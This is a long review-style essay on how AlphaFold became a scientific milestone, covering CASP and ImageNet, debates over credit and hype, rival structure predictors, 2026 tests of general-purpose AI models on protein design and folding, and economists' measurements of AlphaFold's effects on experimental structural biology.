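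CASP's two-year schedule probably made the jump look more sudden, because outsiders saw all of DeepMind's progress since 2018 at once. On many machine learning benchmarks, researchers can test a program whenever they like and publish each improvement.

AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was also above 90, the threshold that CASP's organisers treated as competitive with experiment. Under the stricter threshold of 95, the same score would have counted as a big step towards experimental accuracy, which would have made a weaker headline. Independent assessors had done the scoring, so journalists did not have to rely on DeepMind's word.

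### How 2012 became a date

The ImageNet contest had already produced a milestone in this way. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma around deep learning and says he thinks it took "striking results on a benchmark the community broadly understood" to start changing people's minds.

A single date simplifies what happened, though. Koch and Peterson note that AlexNet's design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, a 1989 network. The main difference was size. Graphics cards let the Toronto team train a network with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000. Neural networks were also making progress on other image collections and in language processing, but histories of AI mostly focus on the one contest.

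Scientists then helped to establish the date. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports that Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton named AlexNet as the catalyst of the deep learning revolution in a 2015 review in *Nature*. Hinton was one of AlexNet's creators, and LeCun had created LeNet. *Persistence Paradox* itself treats 2013 as the first year of the new period, so the date now also affects how researchers divide their data.

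Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking prepared the way for deep learning and then narrowed AI research. They examined 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018. Work on deep learning began to grow rapidly in 2013, while work on the other methods they tracked stagnated. Researchers needed top benchmark scores to publish in the best venues, so the safest choice was to start from the current winner and adjust it. Larger networks and more data reliably raised scores, which favoured companies such as Google and Facebook. Researchers paid less attention to other qualities, such as whether anyone could explain a program's answers.

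They call the result a monoculture, a term for growing a single crop. The term is a little strong for their data, which show that other methods failed to grow, not that they disappeared. A later version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that deep learning and benchmarks reinforced each other. Deep learning did well on benchmarks, and scientists found it harder to judge any other way because its workings were hard to understand.

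Koch and Peterson expect this culture to spread to other sciences, and AlphaFold is their main example. They think structural biologists now have to choose between building on its predictions and continuing to study how proteins fold. The field as a whole can do both, but the two kinds of work may compete for money and students.

### What the sociology of expectations predicts

Some sociologists study how promises about a technology affect its development. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that promises supply much of the momentum for new ventures, especially before the technology has proved useful in practice. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), a journal editorial, introduced the approach. On this view, a promise attracts allies and money, other people make plans that depend on it, and its makers are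 then obliged to keep it. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars founded in 2002, adds that early hype often far exceeds the eventual results.

In AlphaFold's case, the theory predicts that DeepMind and its supporters would promise benefits well beyond the contest, such as new drugs. Researchers and investors would act on these promises before anyone had shown they were realistic. DeepMind would then come under pressure to deliver, and the results would fall short of the boldest claims.

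Even if all this happened, AlphaFold could still have deserved its reputation. People also support a promise because they have good evidence for it, and in 2020 they had the results of a blind test.

### From the announcement to the Nobel Prize

The announcement on 30 November 2020 presented AlphaFold 2 to the public in simple terms, as the winner of a contest and the solution to a problem. ASBMB's *AI makes huge progress predicting how proteins fold* called CASP "the Olympics for molecular modelers" and reported that AlphaFold 2 had "whipped its competitors". The next day, Why Evolution Is True's *Has the problem of protein folding been solved* called the method "above my pay grade" and sent readers to *Nature*'s news report and DeepMind's own post. No scientific paper had been published yet, so most people learned about AlphaFold 2 from journalists or DeepMind.

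In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi wrote that structure predictors were the most united in recognising the advance, even though it made parts of their research obsolete. He saw more mixed reactions on Twitter from people further from the field. In an informal poll he ran there, around 80 per cent of biologists were pretty or very excited, and about 10 per cent were unimpressed.

Estimates of how far AlphaFold 2 was ahead of its time varied widely. In *Folds*, Lorentzen and Jensen quote the Nobel-winning structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan as saying that it came "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". AlQuraishi's unpublished forecast was off by most of a decade. The biophysicist Sosnick (2023) cites a later estimate that put AlphaFold 2 about five or six years ahead of existing methods.

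The blind test convinced people that AlphaFold 2 worked before they knew how it worked. AlQuraishi warned that DeepMind's vague talk at the CASP meeting could "poison the well of goodwill" among researchers who had welcomed DeepMind in 2018, when its team freely answered questions at a poster session. He still expected the work to reach the cover of *Nature* or *Science*, and thought it might one day win a Nobel Prize.

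In July 2021, DeepMind published the paper and the code, so other scientists could finally examine the method and run it. The first version of the database came out later that month, with roughly 350,000 predicted structures, including those of nearly every human protein. David Baker's laboratory released RoseTTAFold at about the same time, showing that a university group could build a similar system.

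Sosnick dates AlphaFold's full impact to these releases rather than to the contest. After the paper came out, he sent his colleagues an email with the subject line "Revolution in structural biology". He wrote that the impact might rival that of genomics, but that this remained to be seen.

The database grew to more than 200 million structures in July 2022. The contest had tested AlphaFold 2 on about 100 proteins that most biologists had no particular reason to care about. With the database, they could look up a structure for almost any protein they worked on. Sosnick considers this the most important change because researchers began to expect that a usable structure would already exist.

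By September 2023, Sosnick was hearing people say "I alphafolded it" almost every day, the way they might say they googled something. This is one scientist's impression, and he was hardly neutral, since he had co-supervised John Jumper's doctorate. But it suggests that some biologists had started to treat AlphaFold as a routine tool.

The prizes officially recognized the milestone and credited it to particular people. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, and Jumper won the Breakthrough Prize, then the 2023 Lasker Award for basic medical research. In October 2024 they shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Baker received the other half for designing new proteins. In its scientific background paper, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awards the prize, called predicting a structure "a different problem" from understanding how a protein folds. In its press release,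 it told the simpler story of a 50-year-old problem and its solution.

DeepMind's openness in 2021 also led scientists to expect the same of later releases. When the company published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without its code, scientists protested in an open letter, and DeepMind released the code about six months later. This fits the prediction that promises become obligations, but scientists might have objected anyway, since journals commonly expect authors to share their code.

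### Critics of the public story

Three historians and philosophers of science, Hocquet, Wieber and Carrier (2025), make the most direct criticism in *And the winner is…Alphafold!*. They accept that AlphaFold predicts structures extremely well and helps crystallographers, but they see its public image as a sales pitch to the drug industry. In the 1980s, software companies used glossy pictures of molecules on new graphics workstations to sell "rational drug design" to drug makers. Hocquet and colleagues think AlphaFold is promoted to the same customers with much the same promise.

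They also connect AlphaFold to a "demo culture" in Silicon Valley, where companies put on impressive public demonstrations of their technology. DeepMind was already famous for AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. CASP suited such a company because it was a contest with a clear winner. AlQuraishi had made a similar point in 2020, noting that DeepMind tended to put its largest resources into projects that would attract wide attention. He added that Hassabis had said the company liked well-defined problems with clear measures of success.

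They also object that Google benefited from the PDB, which anyone may use for free, but does not allow commercial use of AlphaFold 3. Meanwhile, Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, uses the technology to look for new medicines. The criticism is reasonable for AlphaFold 3 but much weaker for AlphaFold 2, whose code and database other companies may use commercially.

In a chapter written in October 2023, Lorentzen and Jensen compare the promises about AlphaFold to those about the Human Genome Project, which produced the first map of human DNA. In 1999 the head of the US genome institute expected personalised tests and treatments for common diseases within a decade. Medicine changed much more slowly, but thousands of scientists came to use the sequence databases every day and found previously unknown microorganisms.

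They expect AlphaFold to follow the same pattern. They predict it will not revolutionise drug design, because a missing structure is rarely the main obstacle to making a drug and most diseases involve many genes and proteins. But they think predicted structures will transform the biomedical sciences within five years by changing how researchers plan projects and experiments.

AlQuraishi had also doubted that AlphaFold 2 would change drug discovery in the short term, because most of the cost comes later in development. The sociologists' prediction about hype may therefore prove right for medicine. It fits structure prediction less well, since DeepMind delivered the code and the database within two years.

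### Whom the story leaves out

A story about a single winner leaves out most of the people who made the win possible. The largest group is the experimenters who put their structures in the PDB. Hocquet and colleagues describe the archive as a pioneering effort in open science, because sharing structures was a bold idea for crystallographers in the 1970s. AlQuraishi thinks the results of the Structural Genomics Initiative, a publicly funded programme to determine protein structures, also helped create the conditions for AlphaFold.

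The people who maintain the databases get even less attention. Some checked and standardised the PDB's entries, and others collected and organised the sequences that AlphaFold 2 compares. Its predictions were less accurate without some of those sequences.

CASP's organisers are also left out. By 2020 John Moult, his co-founder Krzysztof Fidelis and their colleagues had spent 26 years finding unpublished structures and recruiting independent assessors. Without this work, DeepMind would have had to persuade biologists with a test of its own.

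The story also tends to leave out earlier methods. Hocquet and colleagues trace machine learning on proteins back to a 1989 paper by Howard Holley and Martin Karplus. Sosnick points out that Baker's group used coevolution to predict a structure accurately without a template in the 2014 contest. He writes that after the next round, high accuracy already looked achievable with enough sequence data.

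ImageNet's story has similar gaps. Koch and Peterson note that several years before AlexNet, Andrew Ng and his students had shown how to train neural networks faster with graphics cards. They also report that the crowd workers who labelled ImageNet's pictures earned less than the minimum wage.

Such omissions are hard to avoid because a Nobel Prize can go to at most three people. The 2024 committee recognised Baker, one of AlphaFold's main rivals, but for protein design, and it had no place left for anyone from the PDB or CASP.

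### The case for the credit

Donoho, a Stanford statistician, gives a reason to credit the winners less in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023). He thinks recent progress in AI comes mainly from shared data, shared code and open contests. If deep learning had not taken off in 2012, he argues, another method could have attracted the same investment and improved in much the same way. He compares deep learning to a film star whose role another actor could also have played well. Researchers have since found a different kind of program that could have matched AlexNet's gain, though nobody entered one in the 2012 contest.

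Donoho mentions CASP as another contest where scores jumped after machine learning researchers joined, and his argument partly applies to it. Other groups were improving quickly and would probably have reached similar accuracy eventually, but in 2020 none was close to DeepMind. Every group had access to the public structures and sequences that made the result possible, so these can't explain why DeepMind got there first.

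Hocquet and colleagues suggest that computing power explains it, since no university group could match Google's resources. This is part of the answer. AlQuraishi thought training used a lot of computing power by academic standards, but not a surprising amount for such a problem. He was more puzzled by how much the predictions needed, since each protein occupied between 5 and 40 graphics processors for hours or days. But DeepMind later found that it could make predictions with far less. RoseTTAFold is also some evidence that much of the difficulty lay in knowing what to build.

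Sosnick credits the team with a whole new design that built in knowledge of physics and evolution at many stages. He also praises DeepMind for making the code and the database public, which let far more people benefit than a contest win could have. His connection to Jumper is a reason for some caution, but AlQuraishi had the opposite incentive. His group had spent two years on an approach similar to one he thought AlphaFold 2 used, and he admitted it was "a bit painful to get scooped".

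Even so, he gave most of the credit to the team's members and thought a different group within the company would probably have had a different result. This is a good reason to credit the team, but it fits less well with the prizes, which went to two people rather than to all 18 joint first authors.

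## What structure predictors and their contest did after 2020

AlphaFold 2's win affected other structure predictors most, because many had built their careers on the problem. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi wrote that the core field had been "blown to pieces". He thought predictors could work on the cases AlphaFold 2 couldn't handle, look for another route to the same result, or move to a different problem. Experimenters could carry on as before for several years, but predictors had to "instantly pivot or face obsolescence". At the last session of the 2020 meeting, one panellist compared the feeling to seeing a child leave home.

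AlQuraishi advised academics to work out what DeepMind would do next and plan around it. He expected protein complexes to be the most competitive topic, and said anyone who still studied them should publish between CASP rounds so that a DeepMind announcement did not overshadow their results. David Baker's group had done this with trRosetta, a program similar to AlphaFold 1, which it released between the 2018 and 2020 contests. AlQuraishi also warned against spending years on a specialised tool that would be useless for any other problem.

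He considered the study of how proteins fold a safe topic, because it was much harder than predicting structures, had almost no data, and offered little extra publicity to a company that had already declared victory. He did not expect AlphaFold-like progress on it within five years. That forecast has held up, since researchers still have experimental structures of the folding stages for only a handful of proteins. Another topic he considered safe was combining different kinds of experiment with physical simulation to learn what shapes proteins take outside crystals.

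### Rebuilding AlphaFold and moving into design

Many predictors started by rebuilding AlphaFold 2. Baker's group worked from the outline DeepMind gave at the 2020 meeting and had RoseTTAFold running before DeepMind published the full method. RoseTTAFold processes the aligned sequences, the distances between residues and the three-dimensional coordinates in parallel, and passes information between them. It was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, but a laboratory could run it on a single graphics processor.

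AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University led the development of OpenFold. DeepMind's 2021 release let people run the trained network but did not include the code for training a new one, which OpenFold supplied. When the group trained the network on far fewer and less varied structures, it still predicted unfamiliar folds surprisingly well. This suggests that DeepMind did not need every structure in the PDB, although it did need experimentally determined ones.

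Other predictors moved into protein design, the reverse of structure prediction. The designer starts with a shape or a task, such as sticking to a particular virus, and looks for a sequence that will produce it. AlQuraishi had been pessimistic about using AlphaFold for this because a newly invented protein has no related sequences to align. He changed his mind after Baker's and Sergey Ovchinnikov's laboratories designed proteins with trRosetta.

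In 2023 Baker's group published RFdiffusion, which they made by retraining RoseTTAFold. It starts with randomly placed residues and removes the randomness in small steps until a plausible backbone is left. A second network, ProteinMPNN, then picks amino acids that should fold into that backbone. Designers usually check the result with a structure predictor and discard a design if the predicted shape differs from the one they wanted. They thus use prediction programs both to generate backbones and to check designs, which is the kind of reuse AlQuraishi had recommended.

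Some laboratories began to adapt before AlphaFold 2 existed. In a 2024 study, Cavalli found that life-science laboratories hired computer scientists after AlphaFold 1's win in 2018. This supports the view that protein science changed course earlier than the "ImageNet moment" label implies.

Predictors also kept entering the contest. CASP had 215 entries in 2020 and 209 in 2024, and 269 groups had registered partway through the 2026 season, though some may never have submitted a model. DeepMind stayed out of the 2022 round, when accuracy on protein complexes jumped. AlQuraishi was right that complexes would be the next big target, but academics did better on them than his warning suggested, partly because DeepMind had given academics the tools.

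By 2026, rivals also reported outperforming DeepMind's newest public model. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes ESMFold2, an open-source program from Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. The program is based on a protein language model, a network that learns from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Biohub reports that ESMFold2 beats AlphaFold 3 at predicting complexes, including antibodies bound to their targets. Biohub also used it to predict 1.1 billion structures, over 800 million more than the AlphaFold database has. Many of the proteins come from microbes in soil and seawater, which DeepMind had left out.

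Ovchinnikov told Callaway and Naddaf that the results on complexes were impressive but not very surprising. Isomorphic Labs had announced large gains with a proprietary model earlier in the year, and several open models that Biohub had not compared directly with its own were also doing well. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist in Seoul, wanted to know how ESMFold2 would do on proteins unlike any known ones, because his team had found that the first ESMFold did poorly on unusual structures. Even so, AlphaFold 3 had serious competition about two years after its release.

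### How ImageNet's rivals responded

AlexNet's rivals caught up much faster than AlphaFold's. A different team beat AlexNet's score the year after its win, and a new team won every year until the classification contest ended.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error (per cent) | Reduction from the previous winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet, University of Toronto | 15.3 | |
| 2013 | Clarifai, a start-up | 11.7 | 24 per cent |
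| 2014 | GoogLeNet, Google | 6.7 | 43 per cent |
| 2015 | ResNet, Microsoft | 3.57 | 47 per cent |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen, a Chinese government research institute | 2.99 | 16 per cent |
| 2017 | SENet, Momenta and the University of Oxford | 2.25 | 25 per cent |

The first reduction is slightly too small. AlexNet's 15.3 per cent error came from an entry trained on extra images, and without them its error was 16.4 per cent.

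The reductions in 2014 and 2015 were about as large as the one AlexNet made over the runner-up in 2012. They came mainly from deeper networks. AlexNet had eight layers with adjustable weights, GoogLeNet had 22 and the winning ResNet had 152. AlexNet had shown that neural networks were the right approach, but others made most of the improvement. Rivals could copy it easily because the code was public and the equipment was cheap.

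Structure predictors could also copy AlphaFold 2 once its code was released, but there was little left to gain on single chains, whereas AlexNet had started a race to improve image recognition. Predicting protein complexes is the better parallel to ImageNet, because many groups used AlphaFold 2's design to make fast progress on a problem that was still largely unsolved.

Both contests' organisers also had to decide what to do once programs became too good for the test. ImageNet's organisers had already added new tasks, such as finding every object in a picture (2013) and in video (2015), and in 2017 they retired image classification. CASP's organisers kept their contest going by changing what it tests.

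### CASP looks for harder problems

For the 2022 round, CASP dropped contact prediction and refinement, two categories that had been important for years. Contact prediction no longer needed its own test because programs could produce the whole structure directly, and the starting models were already so accurate that refinement could improve them little. In their place, the organisers added RNA structures, small molecules bound to proteins, and proteins with more than one shape.

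After the 2024 round suggested that progress had levelled off, CASP said its main goal for 2026 was to bring about breakthroughs "where deep learning has yet to deliver", especially where success would have practical uses. The table lists the types of structure it chose.

| Type of structure | How the organisers rate current methods | What they planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Immune complexes | A major area of failure, with two promising approaches | A category of their own, covering antibodies, nanobodies and T-cell receptors |
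| Small molecules bound to proteins | Often less accurate than experiments, especially without similar known cases | Predictors also estimate the accuracy of their own models |
| RNA, DNA and their complexes | Usually no better than older approaches | More targets unlike known structures, and less time to predict some of them |
| Proteins with several shapes | A major area of expansion for the contest | Some targets with only low-resolution data |
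| Difficult proteins and complexes | Accurate in many cases, but with critical weaknesses | Membrane proteins, proteins with few known relatives, and structures of over 1,000 residues |

Nanobodies are small antibody fragments, originally from camels and their relatives, and T-cell receptors are the molecules that some immune cells use to recognise infected cells.

For some proteins with several shapes, nobody has a detailed structure to compare the predictions with. Experimenters may have only indirect measurements, such as how a solution of the protein scatters X-rays or how far apart two labelled residues tend to be. A group submits a set of structures for such a target. Assessors calculate the measurements that a protein moving between those shapes would produce, then compare them with the experimental ones. This is a weaker test than comparing coordinates, because quite different sets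 of shapes can produce similar measurements.

CASP also stopped asking outside programs to judge the accuracy of single-protein models, because the programs that build the models already do this reliably. It kept this test for complexes. In the second stage, after the organisers revealed how many copies of each chain a complex contained, the MassiveFold team gave all participants large sets of models made with AlphaFold. Generating many candidates takes a lot of computing power, so sharing them should make the second stage depend more on choosing the right one.

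As a rule of thumb, the organisers consider a target too easy if AlphaFold 3 models it well, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Suppose two programs are equally accurate on average but fail on different proteins. If the organisers pick proteins on which the first one fails, the second will appear to be better. So a program that beats AlphaFold 3 in the 2026 contest may not beat it on ordinary proteins. Average scores could also fall from one round to the next even if the programs improve. CASP acknowledges that the narrower focus also makes good targets harder to find.

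### Results of the 2026 round

The joint team from Nankai University and the Tianjin supercomputer center did well in both the old and the new parts of the contest. 毛 and 杨 report that for single chains it ranked first on overall score and on the accuracy of the whole structure. It was best at predicting how many copies of each chain a complex contains, and it ranked first for immune complexes and for complexes overall, both in the first stage and in the two stages combined. It also ranked first among the automatic servers for complexes of proteins with DNA or RNA, and first in estimating the accuracy of other programs' models.

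The team's system, EnsembleFold, gathers extra evolutionary information and runs several prediction programs in parallel. It then scores the candidate structures and picks the best. The team adapted it to run on Tianhe, one of China's largest supercomputers.

Xinhua's report relies on the supercomputer center, one of the winners, and gives ranks without accuracy scores. A team can come first by a small margin or in a category where every group did badly, so the ranks don't show whether the plateau has ended. The Nankai team's method seems to continue an approach from 2024, when the most successful group on antibodies also generated many candidates with existing programs and chose among them. If better selection explains most of the team's lead, the networks behind the predictions may not have improved much.

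### Chatbots that design proteins

In 2026, AI companies also began to report that general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, could do protein work, though the early results depended heavily on specialised programs. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Anthropic asked its model Claude to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Claude produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets, and roughly 22 to 35 per cent of its designs bound in the laboratory.

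Claude did this by running programs that protein designers already use, including ProteinMPNN and a newer version of RFdiffusion. Anthropic's instructions, about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) long, explained which tools to use, when to use them and which scores to trust. The work took 12,500 hours of processor time, and Horsman estimates that the laboratory tests cost more than $100,000. He sees the advance as making these tools available to non-experts.

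This left open why Claude did better than human designers with the same tools. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, found an answer in a video by Brandon Frenz, a biochemist who designs proteins. Claude's instructions were to score its designs with ESMFold2, which was only a few months old and which few designers were using yet. On this account, much of the credit belongs to people who were still working on structure prediction six years after AlphaFold 2.

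OpenAI's results, published on 24 November, relied less on specialised programs. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's models design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. For one binder, the model suggested how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran a program to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that fit.

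凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of 322 candidate binders for five targets. In laboratory tests, the protein company Onava found that 35 of them, or 10.9 per cent, bound. RFdiffusion's original paper had reported 19 per cent, but the two figures come from separate experiments and are only roughly comparable. Specialised programs, not GPT-6.2, supplied the sequences for OpenAI's binders and chose which ones to test.

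Success also varied a lot between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 18 successful binders for IL-17A, a protein involved in inflammation, but only one for TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells.

The models had much higher success rates when modifying existing proteins than when designing new binders, but this task was easier because the starting proteins already worked. When the models redesigned the loops that six nanobodies use to bind their target, 128 of the 182 new versions (70 per cent) bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of antibody drugs, 179 (66 per cent) still bound.

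OpenAI also ran computer tests of its models on 14 kinds of task. In MotifBench, a program must design a new protein around a fixed piece, such as a binding site. An internal research model succeeded with 43.7 per cent of its designs, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 succeeded in fitting small molecules into proteins 93 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for DiffDock-L, a specialised program. OpenAI warns that memorised examples may have affected scores on some of the benchmarks.

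It also lists predicting a whole structure from a sequence, the task AlphaFold 2 was built for, as a weakness of its models. So the first serious challenge from general-purpose models came in design, where DeepMind had never had the same lead.

### Testing what the models know

A chatbot might do well on proteins because its makers trained it on millions of papers about them, or on the sequence databases themselves. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) separates these explanations by using proteins that almost nobody has written about. The test set has 668 proteins from bacteria and similar microbes, in 167 families whose function is unknown. No family has a solved structure, and none has more than three papers about it.

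Tu gave each model the start of a protein and had it predict the next amino acids, scoring only the first. He then repeated the test with the same protein's amino acids shuffled. A model can get some answers right by guessing common amino acids, and this works equally well on both versions. The difference between the two scores therefore measures how much the model has learned about real sequences.

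| Model | Type | Accuracy on real minus shuffled proteins (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General-purpose | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | Protein language model | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | Protein language model | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General-purpose | 27.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | General-purpose | 2.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | General-purpose | 1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | General-purpose | 0.9 |

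Fable 5.2 was right 54 per cent of the time on real proteins and 9 per cent on shuffled ones. It beat every open protein language model that Tu ran, although those models train only on sequences. The newest Claude models also did better on larger families, as expected if they learned from a database where those families appear more often. But they could still predict 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026 and had no close earlier relative, so they were not just repeating sequences they had seen.

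The GPT models' low scores suggest that GPT-6.2 did not learn sequences on a large scale. This fits OpenAI's explanation of its design results, which is that its models draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. But Tu's test does not rule out other kinds of memory. Several of OpenAI's binder targets are well-studied drug targets, and a model could have learned useful facts about them from papers. Tu also could not test the internal model that produced OpenAI's best benchmark scores.

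*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how well 12 coding agents could predict a protein's shape, which is a different ability from predicting its next amino acid. The agents, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are general-purpose models that can write and run programs. They had a limited time to predict structures from the 2024 CASP round and were not allowed to use any other neural network.

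Fable 5.2 did best, with an average GDT_TS of 56.9 when the agents could search databases of sequences and structures. Without the databases it scored 24.1, barely above the 20 or so that Lupas and colleagues associate with largely random models. The agents' low scores without the databases suggest that they had not memorised the structures of these proteins.

With the databases, the agents nearly matched AlphaFold 3 on proteins that had a close relative of known structure, but they scored less than half as much as it did when a search found no relative to use as a template. The agents also had trouble telling which of their two attempts at a protein was more accurate, and conventional physics-based scores were hardly better than chance at picking it.

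This pattern resembles structure prediction before deep learning, when templates were the most reliable method. In the early 2000s, the best median score across all CASP targets was about 60, though the proteins were different. Roughly matching that score is impressive for a program that wasn't built to predict structures, and Zheng concludes that people had underestimated coding agents. But it is far below AlphaFold 2's median of 92.4, and so far these models are not close to replacing AlphaFold 2 as the solution for single chains.

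General-purpose models can do better if someone trains them for the task. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) taught an existing chat model to predict structures from its own internal representation of a protein. The model became about as accurate as SimpleFold, a dedicated program that works without an alignment. It could also use the predicted structure to answer plain-language questions about what the protein does, and it set a record on a standard test of predicting function. AlphaFold 2 was not designed to answer such questions, and AlQuraishi had expected protein function to be a hard problem for DeepMind.

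In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang doubts that general-purpose models will replace programs like AlphaFold. He tested whether Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 could work out a protein's structure as a human expert would, and monitored its written reasoning for signs that it was remembering the answer. He concluded that the models rely on recall.

The agents' poor results without databases support part of his argument, because a program that could reason from a sequence to a structure should not have needed to look up related proteins. But his objection also applies in part to AlphaFold, which depends on related sequences for much of its accuracy. Lee and Porter have made a similar complaint about its predictions of fold-switching proteins.

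## Measured effects on experiments and on the choice of proteins to study

AlphaFold 2 gave laboratories free predictions of structures that are slow and expensive to determine by experiment. In 2020, experimenters were expected to carry on much as before for a while, with demand for crystallography falling after three to five years, between late 2023 and late 2025. Several groups of economists have now measured what laboratories did.

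After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in July 2021, laboratories continued to deposit experimental structures in the PDB at about the same rate as before, or slightly faster. Hill and Stein found this by counting 61,638 structures deposited from 2017 to early 2024. Their count excludes Covid-19 proteins and includes only one structure when a team deposited many near-identical ones on the same day. The number of papers reporting new structures was also steady, even in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*.

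At first this could have been because laboratories were finishing old projects, since structures take months to reach the PDB. But by the end of the period, more than 60 per cent of deposits came from data collected after the release.

Hill and Stein's count covers only the first few months of the forecast period, and it combines all experimental methods. Crystallography accounted for 76 per cent of their structures, but for little more than half of new deposits in 2025, according to RCSB PDB. Hill and Stein removed duplicates, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but crystallography's share has clearly fallen. Most of the lost share went to cryo-EM, which was already growing fast before AlphaFold 2. The forecast may therefore have been partly right about crystallography, though probably for the wrong reason. Demand for experiments as a whole shows no sign of falling so far.

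### Why laboratories kept solving structures

One possible reason is that structural biologists do not want to give up work they are highly skilled at. Hill and Stein raise this themselves, noting that many of these scientists have tenure and warning that laboratories may keep producing structures past the point of usefulness. They take continued publication in good journals as some evidence against this, but it is fairly weak evidence because the reviewers are often structural biologists too.

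Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight* presents the results as early support for an optimistic view of people working with AI. Whether that is right depends partly on the value of the new structures, which the number deposited does not measure.

Another reason is that experiments can answer questions that predictions can't. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures by Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues, who estimated that about 10 per cent of the residues AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, but an experimenter can find out what shape the protein takes when bound to a particular drug or in a membrane.

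Laboratories might also have kept up their output while switching to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. To check, Hill and Stein looked up AlphaFold's confidence score (pLDDT) for each protein whose structure experimenters had solved. The average fell by about one point after the release, which is very little when individual proteins typically differ from the average by ten points.

Jerry Qian's 2026 working paper *AI in the Lab* did find such a switch. According to Hill and Stein's summary, Qian compared proteins within narrow classes and found that structural biologists moved away from those with average scores above 90, especially when few other researchers needed the structure. Both results can be true, because an average over all proteins can hide a change that affects only the best-predicted ones, particularly if cryo-EM was changing which kinds of protein were studied at the same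 time.

### Predictions as starting models

Experimenters used AlphaFold's predictions mainly to solve structures that would otherwise have been difficult. Crystallographers solved nearly 90 per cent of the crystal structures in Hill and Stein's sample by molecular replacement, which needs a similar structure as a starting model. The starting protein should usually share at least 30 per cent of its sequence with the new one, so before 2021 the method was of limited use for proteins with no relative of known structure.

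Hill and Stein grouped the crystal structures by how closely they resembled anything already in the PDB, then compared how often researchers used molecular replacement before and after the release.

| Similarity to the nearest solved protein | Use before the release | Increase afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None detectable | Just under 50 per cent | 21 points |
| Up to 33 per cent | Over 70 per cent | 12 points |
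| Above 33 per cent | 90 per cent or more | 5 to 7 points |

The gap between proteins with and without a suitable relative had been about 40 points. It began to close only after the release, and by early 2024 it was below 10 points. Researchers can also record in the PDB which starting model they used. By the end of the period, more than half of those working on a protein without a suitable relative named an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10 per cent of those working on other proteins.

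This is the clearest evidence in these studies that AlphaFold changed how experimenters work, because the timing fits and the researchers reported using it. However, it applies to a fairly small part of the field. About 87 per cent of the structures in the sample already had a suitable relative, so their crystallographers could usually manage without a prediction.

### Research on proteins without a structure

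Most biologists who use protein structures never determine one themselves. To measure AlphaFold's effect on these biologists, Hill and Stein relied on the fact that few proteins in Swiss-Prot had an experimental structure before July 2021. AlphaFold's predictions added little to what biologists knew about the proteins that had one, but provided the first detailed models of many of the others.

Hill and Stein used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. The affected group was 502,791 proteins without a known structure ("unsolved"), and the comparison group was 43,855 proteins with one ("solved"). If research on both groups would have grown at the same rate without AlphaFold, any extra growth for the unsolved proteins is AlphaFold's effect.

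Hill and Stein measured research by counting the papers that Swiss-Prot's curators link to each protein, excluding papers that report structures. One linked paper is a 2024 study by the biochemist Andrea Pauli and colleagues of how sperm and egg cells fuse. Pauli's laboratory had found a protein called Bouncer on zebrafish eggs but did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure for another protein, Tmem81, led the team to propose that three sperm proteins join to bind Bouncer, and experiments supported the idea. Curators linked the paper to eight proteins. Hill and Stein counted papers linked to several proteins in different ways, for example by crediting each protein with a full paper or, in this case, an eighth of one.

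The solved proteins had almost nine times as many papers each as the unsolved ones before AlphaFold 2, so Hill and Stein compared percentage changes instead of numbers of papers:

relative change = (U₂ / U₁) ÷ (S₂ / S₁) − 1

If each paper counts in full for every protein linked to it, the estimates imply that the average yearly number of papers on unsolved proteins fell after the release to about 71 per cent of its earlier level, and the number on solved proteins fell to about 61 per cent. Dividing 0.71 by 0.61 gives 1.16, a 16 per cent increase for unsolved proteins relative to solved ones. Other ways of counting give increases of up to 25 per cent. The effect grew over time, reaching 35 to 40 per cent in 2024.

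This increase is only relative, because the number of linked papers fell in both groups. It probably fell because curators take time to work through new papers, not because biologists wrote fewer. This delay doesn't bias the comparison if it affects both groups equally. But if curators became more inclined to add papers on little-known proteins after 2021, that change would explain part of the increase.

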